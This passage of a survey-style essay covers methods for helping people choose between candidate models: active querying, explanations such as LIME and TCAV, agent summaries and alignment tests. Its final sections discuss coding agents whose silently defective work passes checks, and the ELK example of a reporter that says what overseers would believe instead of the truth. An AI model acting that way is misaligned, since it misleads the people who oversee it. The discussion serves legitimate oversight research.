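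APEL generates many large databases at random and keeps the one with the highest information gain. It then deletes records until at most 30 are left, while trying to preserve the gain. The judge sees the request, the database and up to six possible results, along with "none of the above". APEL raises the probability of the candidates that match the judge's answer but doesn't eliminate the rest, since the judge may be wrong.

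Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no computer science degree and no experience of SQL. An average of 2.5 students worked on each of 240 requests, and they saw databases of about eight records. They chose the correct result 72% of the time. After APEL combined their answers with Codex's own estimates, its top candidate was correct for 75% of the requests, up from 59% for Codex alone. Accuracy rose most on requests labelled hard in the dataset, from 43% to 73%, and rose from 78% to 83% on easy ones.

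The correct program was among the candidates for only 88% of requests, and the students' answers led to it in about 85% of those cases. In a separate simulation with a judge who was always right, APEL found the correct program for 91% of requests, out of a possible 94%. The shortfall was 3 percentage points with perfect answers and 13 with the students' answers. Comparing the two gives only a rough estimate of the effect of human error, because the tests used different sets of requests and different answer keys.

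The database experts who originally labelled the dataset also scored 75%. The comparison is somewhat less impressive because those experts had no list of candidates to choose from. Also, two of the study's authors made the new answer key by using APEL themselves, changing 61 of the 240 original programs, so the key may favour the kinds of distinction that APEL is good at revealing. However, the two authors kept the original program whenever a request was ambiguous, and the dataset's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

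Some of the automatically generated databases confused people. They contained meaningless values, put the United States in Asia, gave two entries the same name, or required people to find the maximum of an empty list. Zhong and colleagues changed APEL to prefer more natural databases, but it drops some of these preferences when keeping them would leave no informative question. It has to do this in the cat-and-dog example, because the faulty program can be detected only if two students share a first name, one of the patterns that confused people.

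Other questions were hard for different reasons. Some needed tedious arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. One asked how many friends Kyle has, and students didn't know what to do if there were two Kyles. Another asked which recording company was founded first, but the database only gave the founding dates of orchestras. The right response was that the database didn't contain enough information, but APEL didn't offer that option. A student reported the problem in the comment box, but the system didn't use the comments.

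*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to people who can program. Its system, TiCoder, has a language model write several candidate functions and a set of tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test that comes closest to splitting the candidates in half. The user says whether the test's expected result is right, wrong or undefined.

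In TiCoder's main example, the user wants a function that checks whether a string contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. The description arguably allows either answer, but the benchmark's reference solution rejects the string because it has more than two sequences. The question gets the user to settle a point that they may not have noticed, and that someone with only the written description would have to guess. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, shows that some generated tests contradict the user's intent, so the user can't simply approve every test.

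In a study with 15 programmers, those using TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge AI-generated code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. In a larger evaluation with four language models and two sets of programming problems, the share of problems for which the system's first suggestion was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five questions. But the answers in that evaluation came from the reference solution, so the figure measures how well the tests separate the candidates when every answer is right. TiCoder ranks tests without accounting for how hard they are to judge. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that the approach may fail on complex software, where users may be unable to tell whether a test is correct.

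Questions about outputs may not always work better than a readable description of the programs. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) compared the two in tools that write a small program from a few examples of what the user wants, such as which parts of a text file to put in a table. As many as 10³⁰ programs can fit the examples. When Microsoft let users of one such tool see the top-ranked program, an expert user said they couldn't understand it.

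One interface translates the programs into English and lets the user browse alternatives for each part. The other runs the programs on the user's file and asks about places where the results differ. In a user study, both interfaces significantly reduced errors without changing how long the work took. Participants were slightly more confident in the results when the system asked questions. This surprised the researchers, because earlier users had wanted to see the programs. They suggest that questions alert people to a problem, whereas browsing helps only after someone has noticed a mistake.

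Mayer and colleagues' interface takes its questions from the file that the user wants to process, so it avoids the strange invented data that confused some of APEL's users. But, as with DivDis's unlabelled photographs, the user can't tell apart two candidates that agree on the whole file.

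## Choosing by explanations of what each candidate relies on

A judge who can find out which features each candidate relies on may be able to tell the candidates apart using only ordinary training examples, without any disputed cases. Lee and colleagues did this for their digit-and-vehicle task with Grad-CAM's *heat maps*, overlays that are brightest over the areas that contributed most to a prediction. One head's map was brightest over the digit and the other's over the vehicle, so they could pick the head that used the vehicle.

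That was easy because the researchers had decided beforehand that the vehicle was what mattered. Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could compare the bright region with the true predictive features, or that a program could do so if someone had already outlined the objects in the images. Both methods require someone to know what the true features are.

Explanations change what the judge has to know. A person labeling a chest X-ray has to find the collapsed lung, but they can reject a classifier that relies on a plastic drain if they know that the drain is a treatment. A judge may therefore be able to reject a bad reason without knowing the right answer, but only if the explanation is accurate and the judge reads it correctly.

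### Weighted words

The clearest success with human judges involved text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction at a time. To explain why a classifier put a document in a certain class, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and records the classifier's output for each. It then looks for a simple weighted sum of words, g, that gives nearly the same outputs as the classifier, f, by minimising

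Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

over all the copies z. The factor π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original, so the sum only has to be accurate for similar documents. It can use only a few words, and the judge sees those words with their weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One learned from the original posts, which contain many misleading clues. For example, the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. The other learned from the posts after the researchers had removed many of these clues by hand. They then tested both classifiers on web pages about the two subjects.

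| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had the higher accuracy on held-out posts. The researchers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recruit people who had a basic knowledge of religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each person saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

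The study compared two ways of finding important words, LIME and a simpler method, and two ways of choosing documents, at random or to cover as many important words as possible. A hundred people took part in each of the four combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues report that participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four. Participants did best with LIME and the documents chosen for coverage, and the choice of documents made a large difference.

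The test's design favoured human judgement. The researchers made the better classifier by deleting features they judged irrelevant, so the recruits mainly had to agree with them about which words those were. The results on the web pages confirm that this judgement was right, but the study covers only one pair of classifiers.

In a second study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, had snow behind it. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier was wrong about two of the images, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw the same images with LIME's explanations, which show the patches that mattered most to each prediction,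 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. No comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, so part of the change may have come from the second look.

These results suggest that explanations help when the wrong feature is visible and has a name. The person apparently doesn't need to suspect the feature already, at least when it appears as a word that plainly has nothing to do with the task. The students who mentioned snow at the start did already suspect it, but participants in the newsgroup study seem not to have suspected message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues describe no warning about the headers, and they cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many mistakes on the same posts without noticing the problem.

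### Heat maps

When an explanation highlights a patch of an image instead of a word, a judge has to work out what the patch stands for. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could do this. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption at the bottom. One network's captions always named the object, and another's were random words. The researchers worked out whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption by testing it on pictures without captions.

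They then recruited 50 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person did six tasks about one network, covering the three kinds of object and two kinds of heat map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their heat maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People rated the more important feature higher only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

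This study met all three conditions of the simple account. Both features were visible, and the questions named them and asked directly about the caption. The conditions are therefore not sufficient when the explanation is a heat map.

One likely reason is that heat maps can highlight a conspicuous feature that the model ignores. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some dog-breed classifiers to rely on a tag pasted onto the images and others to ignore it. They scored how closely the heat maps for tagged images matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Across four kinds of heat map, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for classifiers that relied on the tag and from 0.73 to 0.81 for those that ignored it. The gap was wider for X-rays of hands, where the ranges were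 0.65 to 0.81 and 0.46 to 0.61 respectively, but a judge could still easily suspect a sound classifier.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine learning experience to compare two models. One detected buses and trains. The other had learned from mislabelled images and detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 example images with both models' predictions, then answered 12 questions about which model was more likely to be right on a particular image and 3 about which to deploy at a station. Some saw heat maps only with the examples, and others saw them with the questions too. The researchers designed one set of maps, the "oracle", to point to the right answer.

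| Heat maps | Accuracy, maps with examples only | Accuracy, maps with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without heat maps were right 67.8% of the time, and none of the six results differed significantly from that. The confidence intervals imply only about five to seven people in each group, so the study could not have detected a difference of less than roughly 18 percentage points. It gives no evidence that heat maps help, but it can't rule out a useful benefit, or serious harm from the SmoothGrad maps.

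Heat maps were also badly suited to this choice. Both models responded to vehicles, and a bright patch over a vehicle doesn't show which kind of vehicle the model is detecting. The oracle maps did help people describe the problem. About 42% of those who saw them mentioned that one model gave false alarms on cars, compared with 17% of people without maps. But the people who saw the maps did not make significantly better choices.

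In a second task, people predicted how blurring an image would affect a model, and ordinary heat maps seem to have distracted them. Without maps, 83% noticed that the model's negative answers stayed the same after blurring. With ordinary maps, only 12.5% did, and some proposed theories about the angle of the vehicle or streaks of similar colour.

In a much larger experiment, people tolerated heat maps that were obviously wrong. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 people guess the ages of faces in photographs, most of them with help from a model. Some saw the model's real heat maps, which focused on the face. Others saw maps from a different model that had learned to use the background, or random maps that avoided the face. All the predictions came from the same good model. People rated how clear and reasonable the explanations were on a seven-point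 scale, giving the real maps 5.37, the background maps 5.05 and the random maps 4.71. Neither kind of faulty map significantly reduced how closely people followed the predictions.

A background is easy to see and name, so this result also counts against the idea that visibility is enough. However, ignoring the maps was not a bad strategy here, because the predictions were useful. One participant wrote that the model recognised faces poorly but that its ages sounded mostly correct. The study shows that people may overlook a bad reason when the answers look right, as they usually do when all the candidates fit the training data. It doesn't show how people would choose between two models if asked to judge them by their reasons.

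Maps that highlight eye-catching parts of an image, regardless of what the classifier is using, can also make people worse at predicting its answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports this effect in experiments where people studied five of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its answers on seven new images.

### Scores for named concepts

Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative to heat maps, called TCAV, that gives a score to each concept a person wants to test. To find out whether a zebra classifier relies on stripes, a person collects some images with stripes and some without. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two sets using the network's internal activity, which gives a direction in that activity that stands for "striped". The score is

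TCAV score = (zebra images for which a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra output) / (all zebra images)

and it counts only if it differs significantly from the scores of randomly chosen sets of images. The person has to supply the concept, whereas methods such as sparse autoencoders extract features from a network without a list.

In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues compared the scores with the networks' behaviour and found that they closely matched the feature each network used. They describe no test in which people saw the scores. Yet Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write that people in this experiment were "almost always" able to identify the right source from concept scores. They also give the 52% as a share of people, while the original study gives it as a share of judgements. Kim is an author of both papers,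 so the review may draw on unpublished results, but the published study doesn't support the "almost always" claim.

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) repeats the comparison with a version of the method that also shows where in the image a concept appears. For cucumbers, the judge identified the more important feature 96.7% of the time with the new method, 60.0% with Grad-CAM and 51.7% with another kind of heat map. But the judge worked from written prompts and was apparently an AI model, so the result shows that the explanations contain enough information to identify the feature, but not that people would be able to use it.

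Long lists of concepts are hard for people to use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people from Mechanical Turk to predict which of four scenes a network would assign to each of ten images. Some participants ticked the concepts they found in the image, such as a bed or a sofa, and the interface added up the scores for each scene. Others saw ten example images for each scene instead.

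| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct predictions of the network's output | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | not asked | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The predictions in the first three rows follow from the concepts that people ticked. If people had ticked every concept correctly, all the predictions would have been correct, because the researchers used only images for which the explanation matched the network's output. Mistakes in recognising beds and sofas therefore lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points, and people did little better than those who had only examples. Most preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64, but existing methods often use hundreds. This preference for short explanations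 is a serious limit when candidates differ a little on many features, since a list short enough to read may leave out most of the difference.

The scores also depend on the images that define the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network using two sets of labelled images. The main concepts for an ice hockey arena were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with one set, but a plaything and a road with the other. A judge who saw only the second list might reject a good candidate.

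A list can also omit the feature that matters. Yeh and colleagues describe a check for this, called completeness:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

A_model is the classifier's accuracy, A_random is the accuracy of guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone. If these are 90%, 50% and 60%, completeness is 0.25, and the classifier is probably using something that isn't on the list. The check doesn't show what the missing feature is, and it could also fail when two features always occur together. If every cow stands on grass, a list that includes cows but not grass could look complete for a classifier that uses only the grass.

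A judge who has a correct score for the right concept still has to know whether the classifier should be using that concept. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades eye damage caused by diabetes. For mild cases, the network gave weight to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and it often graded these cases too high. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight. Someone without her training could have read the same score without noticing a problem.

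### Explanations in sentences

Newer systems describe a classifier's behaviour in words, which could give the judge a name for a feature that nobody had suspected. *UNBOX* (2026) uses only the classifier's output probabilities to search for phrases that describe whatever most strongly activates a class. It found that one classifier recognised daisies by the background vegetation instead of the flower. It also treats "typing at a keyboard" as a legitimate description of what a classifier might associate with a space bar. These examples don't show how often such descriptions would help people choose better.

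Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tested whether a chatbot could help people use existing explanations of image classifiers. They divided 60 people into three equal groups. One group discussed heat maps and similar explanations with a vision-language model that the researchers had trained for the purpose, another used the same model without the extra training, and the third read about the explanations. Before and after, participants tried to choose the best classifiers using only the explanations. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained chatbot improved people's understanding and use of the explanations much more than either alternative.

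This is encouraging for judges who don't know how to read a heat map. But the chatbot also increased people's trust in the explanations, which would be harmful if the heat map were misleading. Chatbots also make false statements, and the detector the researchers used to filter these out of the training conversations was right only 79.5% of the time on test sentences.

How much an explanation can help depends on what people can do without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies, one on spotting deceptive text and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative. The possible benefit of explanations differed substantially between them. The paper recommends first testing some people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

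### Features that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested how suspicion affects people's ratings of a classifier. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, concept scores, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. They then rated how likely they would be to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives median ratings.

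| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Spurious classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious classifier, with a median of 2. This supports the simple account, because they knew what to look for and had a score labeled with it. The heat-map result counts against the account, since a warning didn't lower the median below 3.

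People might still be able to choose the sound classifier over the spurious one when neither looks clearly bad. With heat maps or concept scores, the sound classifier's median was one point higher than the spurious one's, whether or not people had a warning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers compared each kind of explanation with the others and with predictions alone, but didn't test the difference between sound and spurious classifiers.

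Their automated tests show more clearly why unsuspected features are a problem. When a classifier for hand X-rays relied on a hospital tag, its concept scores for bones and joints were similar to those of a sound classifier. Only a score for the tag itself revealed the problem, and someone had to think of testing for the tag. Heat maps for images without the tag didn't reveal it either. When the spurious feature was a blurred background, heat maps and concept scores both worked poorly even when the researchers tested for it, which supports the condition that the feature be visible.

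Once someone suspects a feature, they may not need an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed which classifiers were spurious by adding the tag to images that the classifier had put in other classes, then counting how often its prediction switched to the tag's class. They called a classifier spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal they tested. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a similar check for text. It finds training texts that contain a suspicious cue but lack the label linked with it, then tests whether the classifier predicts that label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue. If the cue and the label always occur together, the training data contain no such texts and someone has to create them.

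Explanations could therefore help most when nobody knows which feature to test, but that is where Adebayo and colleagues found them least reliable. The newsgroup study is the main exception. Its participants saw two explanations side by side, so any word that appeared in only one of them was a clue about where to look. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to rate each classifier rather than choose between two, so it remains unclear whether unwarned people would have noticed the tag if they had seen a sound classifier's explanation beside the spurious one's.

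## Choosing by watching the candidates act

When the candidates are policies, a judge can watch what they do. Behaviour needs less interpretation than a heat map, but there is far more to review than with a classifier, which gives one answer per image. An agent makes hundreds of decisions in a single run, and most of them would look the same whichever candidate was in control. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour, and point out that people watching long recordings may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens.

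Comparing two agents is also harder than comparing two classifiers, because two agents that make one different move soon face different situations, while two classifiers can label the same image. People have to watch a policy act to judge it, but Armstrong and colleagues could ask about two still images because their candidates were reward functions, which score single images.

Good behaviour in a recording may not carry over to other situations, either. The CoinRun agent, for example, reaches the coin in any recording of ordinary levels. Even when two policies differ in ordinary runs, the difference can be too small to notice. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) trained two driving policies, one that crashed about once every 700 timesteps and one that crashed about once every 640. If crashes are independent, it would take about 640,000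 timesteps of each policy for that difference to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle, and a short clip of one of those would have shown the difference.

### Moments when the choice of action matters

Amir and Amir's method picks out the moments when a wrong move would cost the agent most. It measures the importance of a situation s as

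importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of its future reward if it takes action a, and the maximum and minimum are over all the actions available. When every action leads to much the same result, importance is near zero. The method runs 50 simulated games and keeps five clips of 40 steps, each built around an important moment.

Amir and Amir had people watch summaries of Pac-Man agents of differing skill and choose one to play on their behalf. Some people saw the important moments. Others saw randomly chosen clips, or the first clips from the agent's games, which is what a person would see by watching until they ran out of time. People were significantly more likely to choose the better agent when they saw the important moments. Summaries that avoided showing several similar moments improved people's assessments further.

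Huang, Bhatia and colleagues use a similar measure, the gap between the best action and the average one, to find what they call critical states. They showed 60 people the two driving policies in one of three ways: ten critical states for each policy, ten random states, or a one-minute recording. The people who saw critical states tended to rate the better policy higher, but not significantly. They were significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy when asked whether they would take control in particular traffic situations. Neither of the other groups made this distinction.

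Both methods rely on the agent's own estimates of what matters. This is a problem when the candidates have different goals. An agent that has learned to go to the right may give the coin no value, so running past it wouldn't count as an important moment. The judge would have to notice that the clips never show the agent choosing whether to get the coin.

People don't seem to be good at noticing such omissions. In another study, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues showed 72 people information about a policy for the video game Pong. Most saw sets of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand, some with a deliberate error. People trusted the policy much less when a set showed it making a wrong move than when the set was correct, but their ratings were no lower when a set left out an important situation. There was only weak evidence that the omission made them more likely to take control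 (p = 0.11).

### Moments when two agents disagree

Amir and Amir's method summarises each agent separately. Two good agents may meet the same dangers and respond in the same way, so their summaries can look alike even if they behave differently elsewhere. If the summaries show different situations, the judge can't see what the other agent would have done. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, deal with both problems by running the agents together:

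1. One agent plays as usual.
2. At every step, the program checks which action the other agent would take.
3. If the actions differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the program records where it ends up.
4. The program goes back to the point of disagreement and continues with the first agent.

It then repeats the process with the roles reversed. The judge sees both agents on screen at once, starting from the same place.

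Agents can disagree very often, so the program has to rank the disagreements. Many are trivial, as when one car overtakes on the left and another on the right and they end up in the same position. Amitai and Amir therefore compare the situations that the two agents reach:

importance = |V(where A ends up) − V(where B ends up)|

V adds together the two agents' own estimates of how good a situation is, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1.

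They tested the method with 74 people and three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The agents' average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs, people who saw disagreement clips chose the better agent significantly more often than people who saw separate summaries of important moments. Some people who saw the summaries thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog leaping back and forth between logs. The two groups were about equally confident, despite the difference in accuracy.

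The advantage was less clear in a second study, where 45 people watched cars on a highway and said which of two agents showed more of a certain trait. Here the agents had different reward functions. Disagreement clips did significantly better in one of the two comparisons, mostly because the separate summary of a distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the bottom lane, the other car's preferred lane. In the other comparison, the disagreement clips did somewhat worse on one question, though not significantly. They showed a distance-keeping car in an empty lane, where it could drive fast and looked less careful than it was.

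The ranking formula may also be better at finding differences in skill than differences in goals. Suppose that one CoinRun agent values reaching the coin at 1 and the wall at 0, and another has the opposite values. If the first goes to the coin and the second to the wall, V is 1 in both places, so the importance of the disagreement is zero. The clip that best separates the two goals would rank last. The formula works well when the agents agree about which one ended up better off, as Frogger agents presumably do when one frog reaches a lily pad and the other gets run over. Amitai and Amir describe other ways of ranking disagreements but used this one in both studies.

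### Behaviour chosen to reveal an objective

Another approach is to choose situations in which the agent's behaviour reveals what it is trying to achieve. A self-driving car that merges into an empty lane reveals little about how it balances speed against safety. If another car is in the lane, the self-driving car has to either speed up and cut in or slow down and merge behind. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) searched 21,216 simulated traffic situations for the ones that would best teach people a car's reward function, a weighted sum of five features.

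The search needs a model of what people learn from each example. An ideal observer would rule out every set of weights for which the car's path wasn't exactly the best possible, and a single example was enough for that observer. People can't see such fine differences, so the researchers tried models of a less exact observer, including one who keeps any set of weights whose best path looks close to the one the car took.

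The researchers recruited 191 people and excluded 30 who failed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants predicted which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations. Their score was their confidence in each answer, counted as negative when the answer was wrong. People who saw examples chosen for the observer who goes by visual similarity did significantly better than those who saw the one ideal example (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than a later group who saw eight random situations (p = 0.23).

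One reason was that some examples were one-sided. People who saw the car merge in front of others, but never behind, tended to expect it always to merge in front. They did worse on the missing manoeuvre than people who had seen neither kind of merge. When Huang, Held and colleagues added examples so that every kind of manoeuvre appeared, their method narrowly beat random situations (p = 0.049, without correcting for the number of comparisons). The number of examples made almost no difference.

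This is a serious problem for choosing by clips, since a few good examples can make a judge both more confident and more likely to be wrong about a situation they haven't seen. The study's task was also easier than choosing the intended hypothesis, because people had to predict what the car would do but not decide whether it should. Choosing the examples also requires knowing the car's reward function, so the method suits candidate reward functions better than policies whose goals nobody knows.

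### Tests that an agent has to pass

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) reverse the roles by having the agent answer questions, with the person's values determining the right answers, and compare this to a driving test. They count a robot as aligned in a given environment if every policy that is best under its reward function is also best under the person's.

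They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. If w is the robot's list of weights and Φ(A) is the total of each feature along path A, the robot prefers A to B when

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

With two features, every possible robot is a point on a plane, and the boundary of this inequality is a straight line through the origin that separates robots that give the right answer from those that give the wrong one. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface that cuts the space of weights into two *half-spaces*. A robot that answers every question correctly lies in the region where all the correct half-spaces overlap.

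For example, suppose that if a garden robot has its owner's values, it gets a reward of −1 for each path square it crosses and −5 for each flower square. The robot only ever faces two choices.

| Choice | Across the flower bed | Around the flower bed | Owner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front garden | 2 path, 1 flower: −7 | 6 path: −6 | Around |
| Back garden | 1 path, 1 flower: −6 | 10 path: −10 | Across |

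Let p and f be the robot's actual weights for path and flower squares. To pass the first question, it needs 6p > 2p + f, or f < 4p. To pass the second, it needs p + f > 10p, or f > 9p. Both hold only if p is negative and the penalty for a flower square is between four and nine times that for a path square. A robot with weights of −1 and −6 passes because it takes the routes its owner would want, even though its weights are different. With the same path weight, a flower weight of −2 fails in the front garden and −20 fails in the back.

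Those two questions are enough to test any robot that uses these features. A third question, about crossing one flower square or two path squares, would add nothing because every robot that passes the first two would choose the path. Brown and colleagues remove redundant questions in this way. In one of their own examples, where a robot must reach a goal on an island without going into the water, two questions are enough for three features.

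The guarantee fails if the robot's reward depends on a feature that the test leaves out. Suppose the garden robot also has a weight for frightening the cat. If there is no cat on any of the test routes, this weight is multiplied by zero on both sides of every comparison, so the robot will pass whether it avoids the cat, ignores it or chases it.

A feature can also go unnoticed because it always occurs with another one, as in CoinRun's training levels. If all the flowers in the garden are red, a robot with a weight of −6 on red squares and none on flowers will pass both questions. When the owner plants white flowers in the front garden, crossing the bed lowers the robot's score by 2 instead of 8, so it goes straight across.

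Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. They argue that the features can be as complex as necessary, that newer methods let robots detect when their features can't explain a person's choices, and that a test based on approximate features can still be useful. Their proof also assumes that the robot acts to maximise the same reward function that its answers reflect. A tester who can only watch the robot's actions can't achieve exact verification, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same situation.

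The test also depends on the owner answering correctly. If the owner misjudges the front garden and says "across", the robot with a flower weight of −6 fails and the one with −2 passes. Brown and colleagues built tests from preferences about simulated driving. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of these needed only six questions. In a small pilot with preferences from real people, the test was 72% accurate.

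### Work that looks correct

Without a program to choose revealing cases, a judge has to come up with them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people do this when they check a coding agent's work. The researchers gave each of 36 participants six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

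Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they had fixed the defect and 3.49 when they hadn't. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8).

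People rarely accepted the code without checking it, but many of their checks couldn't have revealed the defect. The table shows how far they got in each of the two rounds. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

| Step reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
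| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

In one task, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible test with a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the code would return the full charge when the total should be zero.

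A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks and was higher among more experienced programmers. The researchers planted the defects, so the study doesn't cover agents whose training has rewarded them for making their work look right.

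The participants judged one piece of code at a time, with no second candidate for comparison. A second program that handled refunds correctly would have given a different total on any case with a refund, and a system like TiCoder could have shown them such a case. This might help a good deal, since participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they produced evidence that could reveal it. But the people who thought of a revealing test probably understood the task better than the rest, so others might not do as well if given the same test.

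## When the judge's mistakes favour the wrong candidate

*Random errors* do little harm. They are independent from case to case and favour no candidate, so enough further answers will outweigh them. *Systematic errors* recur in the same kind of case, and asking more questions only strengthens their effect. They are worst when one of the candidates reproduces the judge's own mistakes.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show next, given the footage so far and a planned series of actions. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. If a plan leads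 to a thief swapping the diamond for a convincing fake, the video can look just as reassuring as if the diamond were safe.

To predict the video correctly, the prediction model must account for the swap somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second head, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They would train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI operates the vault and people can see exactly what happened.

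At least two candidates fit those cases. The *truth-reporting candidate* translates what the prediction model has computed into terms that people use. For example, if the model tracks what is at every point in space, this candidate looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The *belief-reporting candidate* ignores most of the model's calculations and uses only the actions and the video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude. Christiano and colleagues call these candidates the "direct translator" and the "human simulator".

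| What happens | What the camera shows | Truth-reporting answer | Belief-reporting answer | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber swaps in a fake | What looks like a diamond | Gone | Safe | Safe |

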